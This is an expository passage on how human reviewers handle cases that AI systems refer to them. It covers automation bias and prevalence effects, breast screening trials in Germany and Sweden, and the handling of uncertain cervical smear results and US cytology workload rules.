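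Heavier reliance on a system's advice under load could be dangerous in a referral queue, because a system that refers cases when its confidence is low gives its weakest advice on those cases.

### What to show the reviewer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether reviewers should see that advice. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system decided most photographs and deferred the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain middle band. The researchers estimate that this would cut people's work from 302 hours a month to at most about 3.

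They recruited 198 people online, told them about the AI system and gave them ten practice images. Each participant then judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions. The screen showed the AI's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both, or neither. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants' accuracy was as follows, with the right-hand column worked out from the averages in the paper:

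| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing only a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing only a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This seems to be because people and the AI found the same images hard. Without any message, participants agreed with the AI 69.6% of the time where it was right but only 44.9% of the time where it was wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers than a correct one. Participants were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

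The result depends on how often the AI is right about the cases it defers. If that share is s, showing the prediction alone changes accuracy by

5.1 × s − 8.7 × (1 − s)

percentage points, assuming that the two effects stay the same. This is a loss of 1.8 points at the experiment's 50%, and it reaches zero at 63%. In the full test set, the AI was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred, so the loss there would be less than one point. A team should therefore check its own figure, which it can get from reviewers' verdicts, before it decides to hide predictions.

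The benefit of telling people that a case was deferred may not last either. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure time spent. Participants did not know that all 80 images were deferred, and they saw the message on only half of them. In a real review queue, the message would apply to every case, and people may soon stop noticing it.

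Individual volunteers had earlier been right 96.1% of the time on the data used to set the deferral rule, while participants were right about 60% of the time on the deferred images. The gap is partly because the experiment deliberately used images that the AI often got wrong, and the two groups were also different people. Still, a designer who measures reviewers on ordinary cases will probably overestimate h, the success rate of human review, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90%.

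*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) divided 259 clinicians into three groups, which saw no AI predictions, all of them, or all except the potentially harmful ones. The clinicians read each case before any prediction appeared, then made a diagnosis and chose treatments. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from following bad advice but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a blank space is a poor way to show an undecided outcome, and the screen should state that the system has not cleared the patient.

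Showing a wrong answer can do far more damage than it did in the Serengeti task. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, included four abnormal chest X-rays that the AI wrongly called normal. Without AI, radiologists missed 2.7% of these. When shown the AI's result, they missed 33.0% if the result would be kept on file, 26.7% if it would be deleted, and 20.7% if it would be kept and the display also put boxes on the image. These estimates are rough because they come from only four X-rays, and the confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%.

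So the best-supported screen for a referred case shows that the case was referred but hides the system's guess, at least until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This is in tension with the EDPS checklist, which calls for displaying confidence scores. Bondi and colleagues leave open whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help.

### How a filter changes the reviewer's error rate

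People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants in a visual search task missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. One explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find a target inspect less of each image before answering "absent", so they never look at many of the targets they miss.

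The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets gave participants short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms.

A system that refers only some cases changes how common targets are in the reviewers' queue. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 40 of them have cancer. If an AI refers 500 women, including 36 of the 40, then 7.2% of the referred women have cancer, compared with 0.4% of all the women screened and 0.04% of the 9,500 whose mammograms nobody reviews. If the hospital changes the referral threshold, the rates in the referred and unreviewed groups change, and the reviewers' error rate may change with them.

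In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years, but the radiologists were not told the proportion. At the original screening, radiologists had recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer and 6 of the 379 healthy women. In the new reading, without AI, the numbers rose to 307 and 124. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to flag images. Other differences could also have contributed, because the new readers had no earlier images or patient histories and their answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

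The prevalence effect also makes below-threshold testing less reliable. In the mammogram example, a reviewer who checks a sample of the 9,500 unreferred images will almost never see a cancer, so she is likely to miss some of the few in the sample. The audit would then make the AI look safer than it is. Mixing the sample, unlabeled, into the ordinary queue should help, because reviewers would see cancers more often.

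A test with AI-filtered images produced the opposite pattern. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed how strongly filtering can skew the mix of cases sent to people. They trained three systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, each system deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

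In one experiment, 226 online participants classified 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, without being told whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. Participants recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up 90%. Participants also recognised a smaller share of non-smooth galaxies when those were more common.

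Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Psychologists call this the *test-taker's effect*, after students who change a correct answer because they have just ticked "B" four times. The figures fit that explanation fairly well. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants called only about 57% of them smooth, but would have called about 67% smooth if they had been as accurate as the balanced group. Participants in the two skewed groups were also more often wrong when they switched answers after a longer run. But this analysis was exploratory, and Pesenti and colleagues do not regard it as conclusive.

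The two effects may run in opposite directions because the tasks differ. Someone who stops searching early can easily miss a small tumour, whereas a galaxy is plainly visible and only its category is in doubt. A referral system can produce both kinds of task. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. This would help reduce the test-taker's effect, but it might make reviewers who are searching for rare targets give up even sooner.

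### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments with online participants had low stakes. Bondi and colleagues paid a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes, and Pesenti and colleagues paid £1.20, with a £5 bonus for the 15 best performers. Bondi and colleagues also gave their test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti images. Mentioning the deferral helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat. The team does not expect its specific results to hold across datasets or levels of expertise.

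Short sessions leave out fatigue, which the models in the previous section are meant to capture. Pesenti and colleagues limited the task to 150 images for this reason, and accuracy did not change over the session. Leaving out fatigue makes the effect of the mix easier to isolate, but the experiment does not show how the mix and a long shift would combine.

Experimenters also need to know the right answers, so they tend to use clear cases. Pesenti and colleagues removed poor images, unusual viewing angles and galaxies on which fewer than 60% of earlier annotators had agreed. A working system ought to refer cases like these to reviewers, so real reviewers would probably face harder cases than the participants did.

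Liability could make reviewers take more care, or it might make them fear having to explain why they overrode the machine. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists repeated the AI's mistake more often when its result would stay on file. This hints at the second effect, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The prevalence effect has the best support outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared clinicians' mammogram readings in two settings. In one, the clinicians knew they were in an experiment, and half the cases had cancer. In the other, they believed they were doing their normal work, and 1% of the cases had cancer. Clinicians missed cancers at work that they found in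 the experiment. Low motivation is unlikely to explain this, because they believed the patients at work were real.

An organisation can use the same method to measure h for its own reviewers under real load, by placing cases with known answers in the live queue and comparing busy hours with quiet ones. It should not expect the inserted cases to make reviewers more accurate, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

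## Breast screening: a randomised trial and a German deployment

In breast screening, unlike in the laboratory experiments, trained reviewers decide about real patients, and there are enough patients to count the cancers the reviewers miss. In a German deployment, radiologists saw an AI system's assessment only where the system was confident. In a Swedish randomised trial, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

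### Double reading and the consensus conference

In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist review it together at a *consensus conference*. If they still find it suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or MRI scan.

The programme therefore had a referral system before it had any AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the study of the German deployment. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their cases sent to the conference. Radiologists recalled 42 women, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were diagnosed with cancer. Each conference takes at least three people at once, so an AI tool that reduces the number of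 first readings can still add to the total work if it sends more cases to the conference.

### A tag, an alert or nothing

The AI system in PRAIM comes from the Berlin company Vara. What the radiologist sees depends on how confident the system is:

- If it is confident that a mammogram is normal, the case carries the tag "normal" in the worklist. The radiologist still reads it.
- If it is confident that a mammogram is suspicious, nothing appears at first. The radiologist reads the images unaided, and if she calls them clear, an alert pops up with the suspicious area marked. She must then accept or reject it.
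- In all other cases, the system offers no opinion.

The thresholds aim to tag about 60% of cases as normal and to trigger an alert on 1.5%, which leaves almost 40% undecided.

Holding back the alert fits the laboratory evidence that reviewers should record their own view before they see the AI's. It also means an untagged case looks the same whether the AI rated it uncertain or suspicious. An earlier experiment suggested that clinicians may take a missing prediction as reassurance. That seems less likely here, because more than half of cases carry an explicit "normal" tag and the untagged ones stand out.

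Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed this design under the name *decision referral* in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They simulated it on past mammograms, including 82,851 from two German sites that had supplied no training data. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the "cancers found" column gives the share of those. The three decision-referral rows use the same alert threshold and differ only in how readily the AI tags a case as normal.

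| Arrangement | Tagged normal, no reader | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist without AI | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | not applicable | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, cautious setting | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, loose setting | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist, but the combination did better than either, because the AI decided only the cases it was confident about. The table also shows why the manager might be tempted by the loose setting. Compared with the main setting, it spares radiologists another 11% of the cases and still looks better than a single radiologist, but it misses another 1.5% of the cancers.

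Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every tag and every alert, so they did not have to model how radiologists behave. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw.

### What the German programme found

In PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. For each case, radiologists could choose Vara's viewing software or their usual program. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. The other 201,079 women are the control group.

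This freedom gave the AI group more than its share of easy cases, with 59.4% tagged "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group. The tags were visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read all the tagged cases in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because readers' markings were easier to display at the consensus conference if everyone had used the same program, and because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study.

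Eisemann and colleagues learned of this from feedback sessions and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the cases so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and on whether the AI had tagged them. The weighting made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
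| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Consensus conferences | 124 | 109 | 113 | 111 |

After adjustment, the AI group had one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, a 17.6% increase (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small differences in recalls and conferences could be due to chance.

The detection result looks fairly solid, since its direction is the same with and without the weighting. The recall result is less certain, because the unadjusted rate was 16% higher with AI and became lower only after statistical adjustment. In a placebo check, where there should have been no effect, the method produced one of only 0.8%, but with a margin of roughly ten points either way. The weighting also cannot correct for a radiologist who moved the most suspicious of the untagged cases to the other viewer. That would have lowered both detection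 and recalls in the AI group, so the results may understate both the gain in detection and the recall rate with AI.

About 0.6 of the extra cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Learning how many will take several years of follow-up.

### Following the alerts

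In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms triggered the alert. It did not appear for 1,726 of them because the radiologist had already called the images suspicious. It appeared for the other 2,233, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. After the conference, 541 of these women came back for tests, and 204 had cancer.

That is one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, a very good yield for an interruption. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because the second reader could have caught some of them independently. Still, the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alert could account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

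Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, or 52% of those they saw. When the study came out, no one knew how many of these women had cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues left the question to a follow-up after two to three years. Of the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was half as common among the rejected alerts, radiologists dismissed about 110 correct warnings, and if it was a tenth as common, about 22. This is selective feedback at the reviewer's end, because rejecting an alert usually closes the case until a tumour appears.

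Radiologists also overrode the "normal" tag, though much less often. They sent 8,032 tagged cases to the conference, about 5% of those tagged in the AI group. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or one per 95 recalls. Among untagged cases, one cancer was found per six recalls.

A Scottish evaluation found far fewer cancers per alert than PRAIM. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different AI system alongside routine double reading of 10,889 women's mammograms. If the AI suggested a recall and the radiologists had not, the case was reviewed again. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, or one cancer per 122 reviews. The yield was lower partly because two readers had already examined these mammograms. The AI's threshold was also far more sensitive. The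 vendor had recommended recalibrating it before the start, but time and governance rules did not allow it.

### Why removing the easy cases saves less than it seems

Vara's software timed the readings in the AI group. Tagged cases took 39 seconds on average, and the rest took 67. Per 1,000 mammograms, one reader's time divides as follows:

| | Cases | Mean time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 594 | 39 seconds | 6.4 hours |
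| Not tagged | 406 | 67 seconds | 7.6 hours |
| All | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 14.0 hours |

If nobody read the tagged cases, the number of readings would fall by 59%, but reading time would fall by only 46%. The second figure uses mean reading times, which may include interruptions, such as a phone call taken with a case still open. A rough check with the medians, which such pauses hardly affect, gives a smaller saving of about 42%.

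This difference is enough to overload a department. Suppose reading takes up 75% of the hours a department sets aside for it. If a manager cuts those hours by 59% to match the fall in cases, the department has 41% of the hours for 54% of the work, and utilisation rises to about 100%.

The remaining work is also harder in ways that reading time does not measure. In the AI group, the untagged cases contained 15.7 cancers per 1,000 and 23% of them went to the conference, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 and 12% in the group as a whole. A radiologist who reads only untagged cases has no run of quick, clear cases between the doubtful ones. The higher proportion of cancers may also change how often she misses one, given the prevalence effect seen in the laboratory.

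The timings also do not show how long the tagged cases would take without a tag. Radiologists could open these cases in a separate list and read them one after another, and knowing the AI's verdict probably helped them read faster. Vara's software could not time the control group, so PRAIM does not show whether radiologists read faster overall with the AI than without it.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated full automation, in which every tagged case counts as normal and no radiologist sees it. The detection rate stayed at 6.7 per 1,000, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were in tagged cases. The recall rate fell to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group's. First readings fell by 57% but conferences by only 19%, because the AI would not have tagged most of the cases that radiologists discuss.

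The simulation is encouraging, but it counts only cancers that somebody found. If the tag led both radiologists to overlook a tumour, the woman counts as healthy with or without automation. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on the untagged cases if they stopped reading the easy ones.

### Sweden: one reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to the trial abstract distributed by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical (2024), radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*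 that radiologists recalled women in the riskiest 1% by default, unless they saw an obvious false positive.

If a tenth of cases score 10, the programme needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a saving of 45%. The trial came close to that, with 48,444 (44%) fewer readings in the AI group, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. The AI group had 65 more consensus meetings and seven more false positives than the control group, which is practically no difference in a trial of this size.

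The final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These are the closest thing screening has to a count of its own misses. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women, whom the trial assigned at random to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading:

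| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the trial doesn't quite establish a reduction. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to a modest increase. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more, and it did so by a narrow margin.

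The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, yet all of them raise the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for cancers in situ, which are more likely to lead to needless treatment.

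At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and two read every mammogram in PRAIM. MASAI supports dropping the second reader for low-risk mammograms, but neither study tested having no reader. The argument for leaving normal mammograms entirely to the AI still relies on simulations.

MASAI is the stronger test of whether AI-supported screening works because it assigned women at random, whereas in PRAIM the assignment depended on radiologists' habits. Some of PRAIM's authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for Vara, which funded the earlier simulation by Leibig and colleagues. But PRAIM included mammography machines from five manufacturers and did not select among radiologists, so it is closer to what a health service would get from simply installing the software. MASAI took place in one country and, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), used a single mammography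 vendor.

MASAI also tested risk scores, marks on the images and fewer second readings together, so the trial cannot show which of these helped. PRAIM is more informative about that because it records what radiologists did with each alert.

### When the second queue grows

Neither design overloaded the consensus conference, but other designs can. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, most of them simulations on past mammograms. Where AI sorted cases by risk, first readings usually fell by 44% to 70%, and the number of cases needing *arbitration*, a further human decision after the first readings, fell or stayed about the same. Where AI replaced one of the two readers, first readings halved, but arbitration rose by 270% and 305% in two large simulations. Someone must settle each disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist, and an AI that flags many more cases than a second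 radiologist would creates many more disagreements. In the simulation with the 305% rise, a stricter threshold reduced the rise to 113%.

Norwegian timings suggest how the 305% rise in arbitrations could affect staff time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report a mean of 41 seconds per reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds per consensus discussion, with two or three radiologists present. Replacing one reader saves one reading per woman, or about 11 hours per 1,000 women. The rise amounted to 150 more arbitrations per 1,000 women. If each took an average of 2.5 radiologists 2 minutes 12 seconds, they would add almost 14 hours of work, and the department would lose time overall. If one person settled each case alone in the same time, they would add 5.5 hours, and the department would still save time.

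The Scottish team also found that the reduction in workload depends on how many people settle a case. Their main design would reduce human readings by 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three. These figures cover only the mammograms that the AI could process. It excluded about 10% as outside its intended use. In practice, two radiologists would still have to read those, which would lower the 31% reduction to about 28%.

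Recalls add a third, slow stage of work. Hovda and colleagues estimate that Norwegian radiologists spend 6.5 person-years annually on reading screening mammograms, 2.9 on consensus and 6.2 on examining recalled women. Replacing one reader would save 3.3 person-years, less than 5% of radiologists' total work at the breast centres, most of which is not screening. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, the extra examinations would cancel the saving.

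### Neither study tested an overloaded service

PRAIM compared cases read with and without AI, and MASAI randomised women to a method of reading. Neither varied the radiologists' workload. Eisemann and colleagues report how long a reading took, but not how long a mammogram waited to be read or how many a radiologist had already read that day. A service would need to know that number before setting a limit on daily workload. The Scottish simulations have the same gap, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that readers perform equally well whatever their workload.

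HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes a London study in which the AI completed a reading in an average of 17.7 minutes, while the first human reader took 2.08 days. The human reading itself probably takes about a minute, so nearly all of the two days must be queueing and time off shift. Fewer human readings should shorten that wait if staffing stays the same. Jessie Gommers, quoted by the medical news outlet AJMC, says only that the freed time "might shorten the waiting times", and a hospital could instead use it to fill gaps elsewhere.

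England has since begun a much larger trial, at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays. Understaffed services are the most likely to buy such a tool, and their radiologists may have the least time to reconsider a case when an alert contradicts them. A trial could examine this with little extra work by logging the backlog when each alert appears, then checking whether radiologists reject more alerts when the backlog is long and how many of the cases with rejected alerts turn out to be cancer.

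## Cervical smears: a named category for uncertain results

In PRAIM, a mammogram that the AI system could not classify with confidence carried no tag. In cervical screening, people have assigned a named result to uncertain cases for more than 35 years. For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory specialist called a cytologist examines them under a microscope. If the cells look abnormal but not clearly precancerous, the result is "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASC-US. More than two million American women a year were receiving this result by 2001, according to *Comparison of three management strategies for patients with atypical squamous cells* (2001).

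### How the category became narrower

Laboratories report smears using a standard vocabulary called the Bethesda System. Its first version introduced the uncertain category for smears that were not normal but lacked some features of a definite lesion, according to *Prevalence of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grades II/III and cervical cancer*. The original plan was to send all women with uncertain results for *colposcopy*, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument and can take a biopsy. Many of these women turned out to have no precancer.

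A 1991 revision encouraged pathologists to state whether the changes looked more like early cancer or a reaction, for example to an infection. In 2001, another revision moved the most worrying smears into a separate category, ASC-H, for cells that might come from a high-grade lesion. A single uncertain category would have hidden the higher risk in this group. *HPV-DNA testing for cervical cancer precursors* reports that biopsies find moderate or severe precancer (CIN2 or worse, on a scale from CIN1 to CIN3) in 5% to 17% of women with ASC-US and in 24% to 94% of those with ASC-H.

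ASC-US is still a vague category, and even expert pathologists often disagree about which smears belong in it. US regulations therefore require a senior specialist, normally a pathologist, to confirm every ASC-US result. The cytologist passes the slide to the pathologist, and a pathologist who can't settle the matter refers the patient for another test.

### Three ways to follow up an uncertain smear

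The ASCUS/LSIL Triage Study (ALTS) randomly assigned 3,488 women with ASC-US to three strategies for that next step (*Results of a randomized trial on the management of cytology interpretations*). One strategy was to test for the high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. The referral rules below come from *Performance of cytology and human papillomavirus testing*, and the results come from a commentary on MDedge.

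| Strategy | Who had colposcopy | Share referred | Sensitivity for CIN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate colposcopy | Everyone | 100% | 53.6% |
| HPV test | Women with high-risk HPV, plus a few with a high-grade smear | 55.6% | 72.3% |
| Repeat smear | Women whose new smear showed a high-grade lesion | 12.3% | 54.6% |

The sensitivity figures are percentages of all the CIN3 that doctors found over two years, so a lesion that developed after the first examination counts as missed. Even allowing for this, examining every woman immediately caught surprisingly few cases, only about half. Colposcopy itself misses lesions, so a model built on the assumption that the final reviewer is infallible would have greatly overestimated this strategy's sensitivity.

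It is less clear why the HPV strategy caught more CIN3 than immediate colposcopy while referring far fewer women. The doctors probably knew that nearly every woman referred to them in that group had HPV, which may have made them search harder. That would fit the prevalence effect seen with mammograms.

The best choice also depends on how many colposcopies a clinic can do. Suppose 7% of women with ASC-US have CIN3 within two years. Immediate colposcopy then requires about 27 examinations per lesion found at the first step, compared with 11 for the HPV strategy and 3 for the repeat smear. Using the HPV test instead of the repeat smear finds 12 more lesions per 1,000 women but requires 433 more colposcopies, or about 35 for each extra lesion. Most clinics would accept that, but one with a six-month wait for colposcopy might not.

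MDedge's *The ASCUS cytology challenge* treats the three strategies as equally effective at diagnosing CIN3 and recommends the cheapest. This is reasonable over the full two years, because the trial gave every woman more smears and a final colposcopy, but it relies on women coming back for them. *Comparison of Hybribio-H13 and Hybrid Capture 2 human papillomavirus tests* reports that 80% of the 2,661 women in a later Colombian trial of the same strategies attended the final visit. Attendance may well be lower in ordinary care.

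### Why a different test beats a second look

If two readers each miss 30% of lesions and their errors are independent, they will both miss only 9% of them. But their errors are rarely independent on the same slide. If a slide contains only a few abnormal cells, both readers will struggle, so the share of lesions that both miss may be close to 30%. The Serengeti experiment had the same problem, because people and the AI found the same photographs hard.

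A repeat smear is somewhat better, since it samples new cells. A normal second smear is still not an all-clear, because the new sample may have missed the abnormal cells. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989) warned that using a second smear to confirm or refute the first was "often a misleading practice".

An HPV test does not depend on anyone judging how the cells look. *Guidelines of the Italian Society for Virology on HPV testing and vaccination* cites a meta-analysis of both tests in women with ASC-US. The last two rows below combine its figures with one from *High-risk human papillomavirus genotyping in women with atypical squamous cells*, which reports that 11.4% of women in ALTS had CIN2 or worse.

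| | Repeat smear | HPV test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 57.6% | 84.4% |
| Specificity | 81.8% | 72.9% |
| Chance of CIN2 or worse after a positive result | 29% | 29% |
| Chance of CIN2 or worse after a negative result | 6% | 3% |

A positive result means about the same on the HPV test as on a repeat smear, but a negative HPV result is much safer to act on, so a doctor can return women who test negative to routine screening. Follow-up data also favour the HPV test, though by a smaller margin. Among 1,976 women in a study summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, the two-year risk of CIN3 was 2% after a negative HPV test and 3.1% after a normal repeat smear.

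This is a reason for designers of AI systems to refer uncertain cases to a source of new information where one exists, since a second person looking at the same image may add little.

### Too many uncertain results, or too few

A named category is easy to overuse, since a cytologist who reports ASC-US can hardly be accused of missing a lesion. *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology* cites a recommended ceiling of 5% of patients for all atypical squamous cell (ASC) results. Thyroid cytology has its own Bethesda System, with a similar category whose ceiling is 10%, raised from 7%. A higher ceiling makes sense for thyroid samples because doctors take them from lumps that already look suspicious, whereas most women who have a smear are healthy.

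A fixed ceiling is unfair to a clinic with high-risk patients. If the clinic reports 8% ASC and 4% definite lesions, it breaks the 5% rule, although it may be no less decisive than a laboratory that reports 3% and 1.5%. Laboratories therefore also track the ratio of ASC to definite squamous intraepithelial lesions (SIL), which is 2 in both cases. The recommended maximum for this *ASC/SIL ratio* is 3, and some researchers suggest treating a ratio below 1.5 as a sign that the laboratory may be missing lesions. The lower limit is useful because a laboratory could otherwise stay under the maximum by calling doubtful smears normal.

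*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) tested whether the ratio tracks sensitivity, the share of abnormal smears that screening catches. The correlation was at least 0.83 when a laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, but no more than 0.64 at 88%, and it disappeared at 95%. So the ratio can help identify a poor laboratory, but it does little to distinguish between good ones.

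Actual ASC-US rates vary widely between laboratories. *Diagnostic Yield and Performance of a Large Population-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Program* cites a College of American Pathologists survey in which the median laboratory reported ASC-US in 5.6% of smears, with a range from 1.1% to 13.3%. More than half of these laboratories therefore exceeded the recommended 5%.

A steady ASC-US rate doesn't prove steady quality either. *Cervical screening under wartime* reports that one Ukrainian laboratory's volume rose from 145,262 smears in 2021 to 269,161 in 2025, while its ASC-US rate barely changed, from 4.56% to 4.45%. Over the same period, the share of high-grade lesions fell by half, from 0.62% to 0.31%. The laboratory may have been receiving smears from healthier women, or busier staff may have been missing lesions, and the ASC-US rate doesn't show which.

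### A legal limit on slides per day

The United States limits how many smears one person may read in a day. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which opposes the regulation, traces it partly to a February 1987 Wall Street Journal article by Walter Bogdanich about a woman who died of cancer. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), also critical, says that several women died after high-volume laboratories under state contract wrongly cleared their smears. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Three professional societies opposed the law, and cytologists argued that none of the laboratories at fault had professional accreditation, implying that the problem was a few bad laboratories and that a federal limit was unnecessary.

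In 1989, regulators closed Central Pathology, a Californian laboratory that processed about 2,600 smears a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Shut for Misdiagnoses Also Served Out-of-State Clients*. State reviewers found 143 cases in which it had missed possible signs of disease, but no missed cancers, and the laboratory disputed the findings. After the closure, the smears still had to be read, but the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Shutdown Causes Backlog in Processing Pap Smear Tests* describes doctors with nowhere to send their slides amid a severe shortage of cytologists.

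Under the current federal rule, section 493.1274 of Title 42 (published on eCFR), nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit covers all of a person's workplaces, and employers may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytologist, based on her accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.

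The rule also requires below-threshold testing. Before the laboratory reports results, a second qualified person must re-read at least 10% of the cases that cytologists called negative, including some from high-risk patients. When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-read her negative smears from the previous five years. These reviews give the laboratory some feedback on its negative results that it would not otherwise get.

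The 10% sample is too small to catch most errors, and it is also a weak measure of a cytologist's accuracy. Suppose she reads 100 slides a day, calls 94 negative, and misses a lesion in one of every 500 negatives. The second reader checks about nine of the negatives a day, so the sample will contain one of her misses about every 11 weeks. Her six-monthly assessment would be based on two or three errors, if the second reader notices them.

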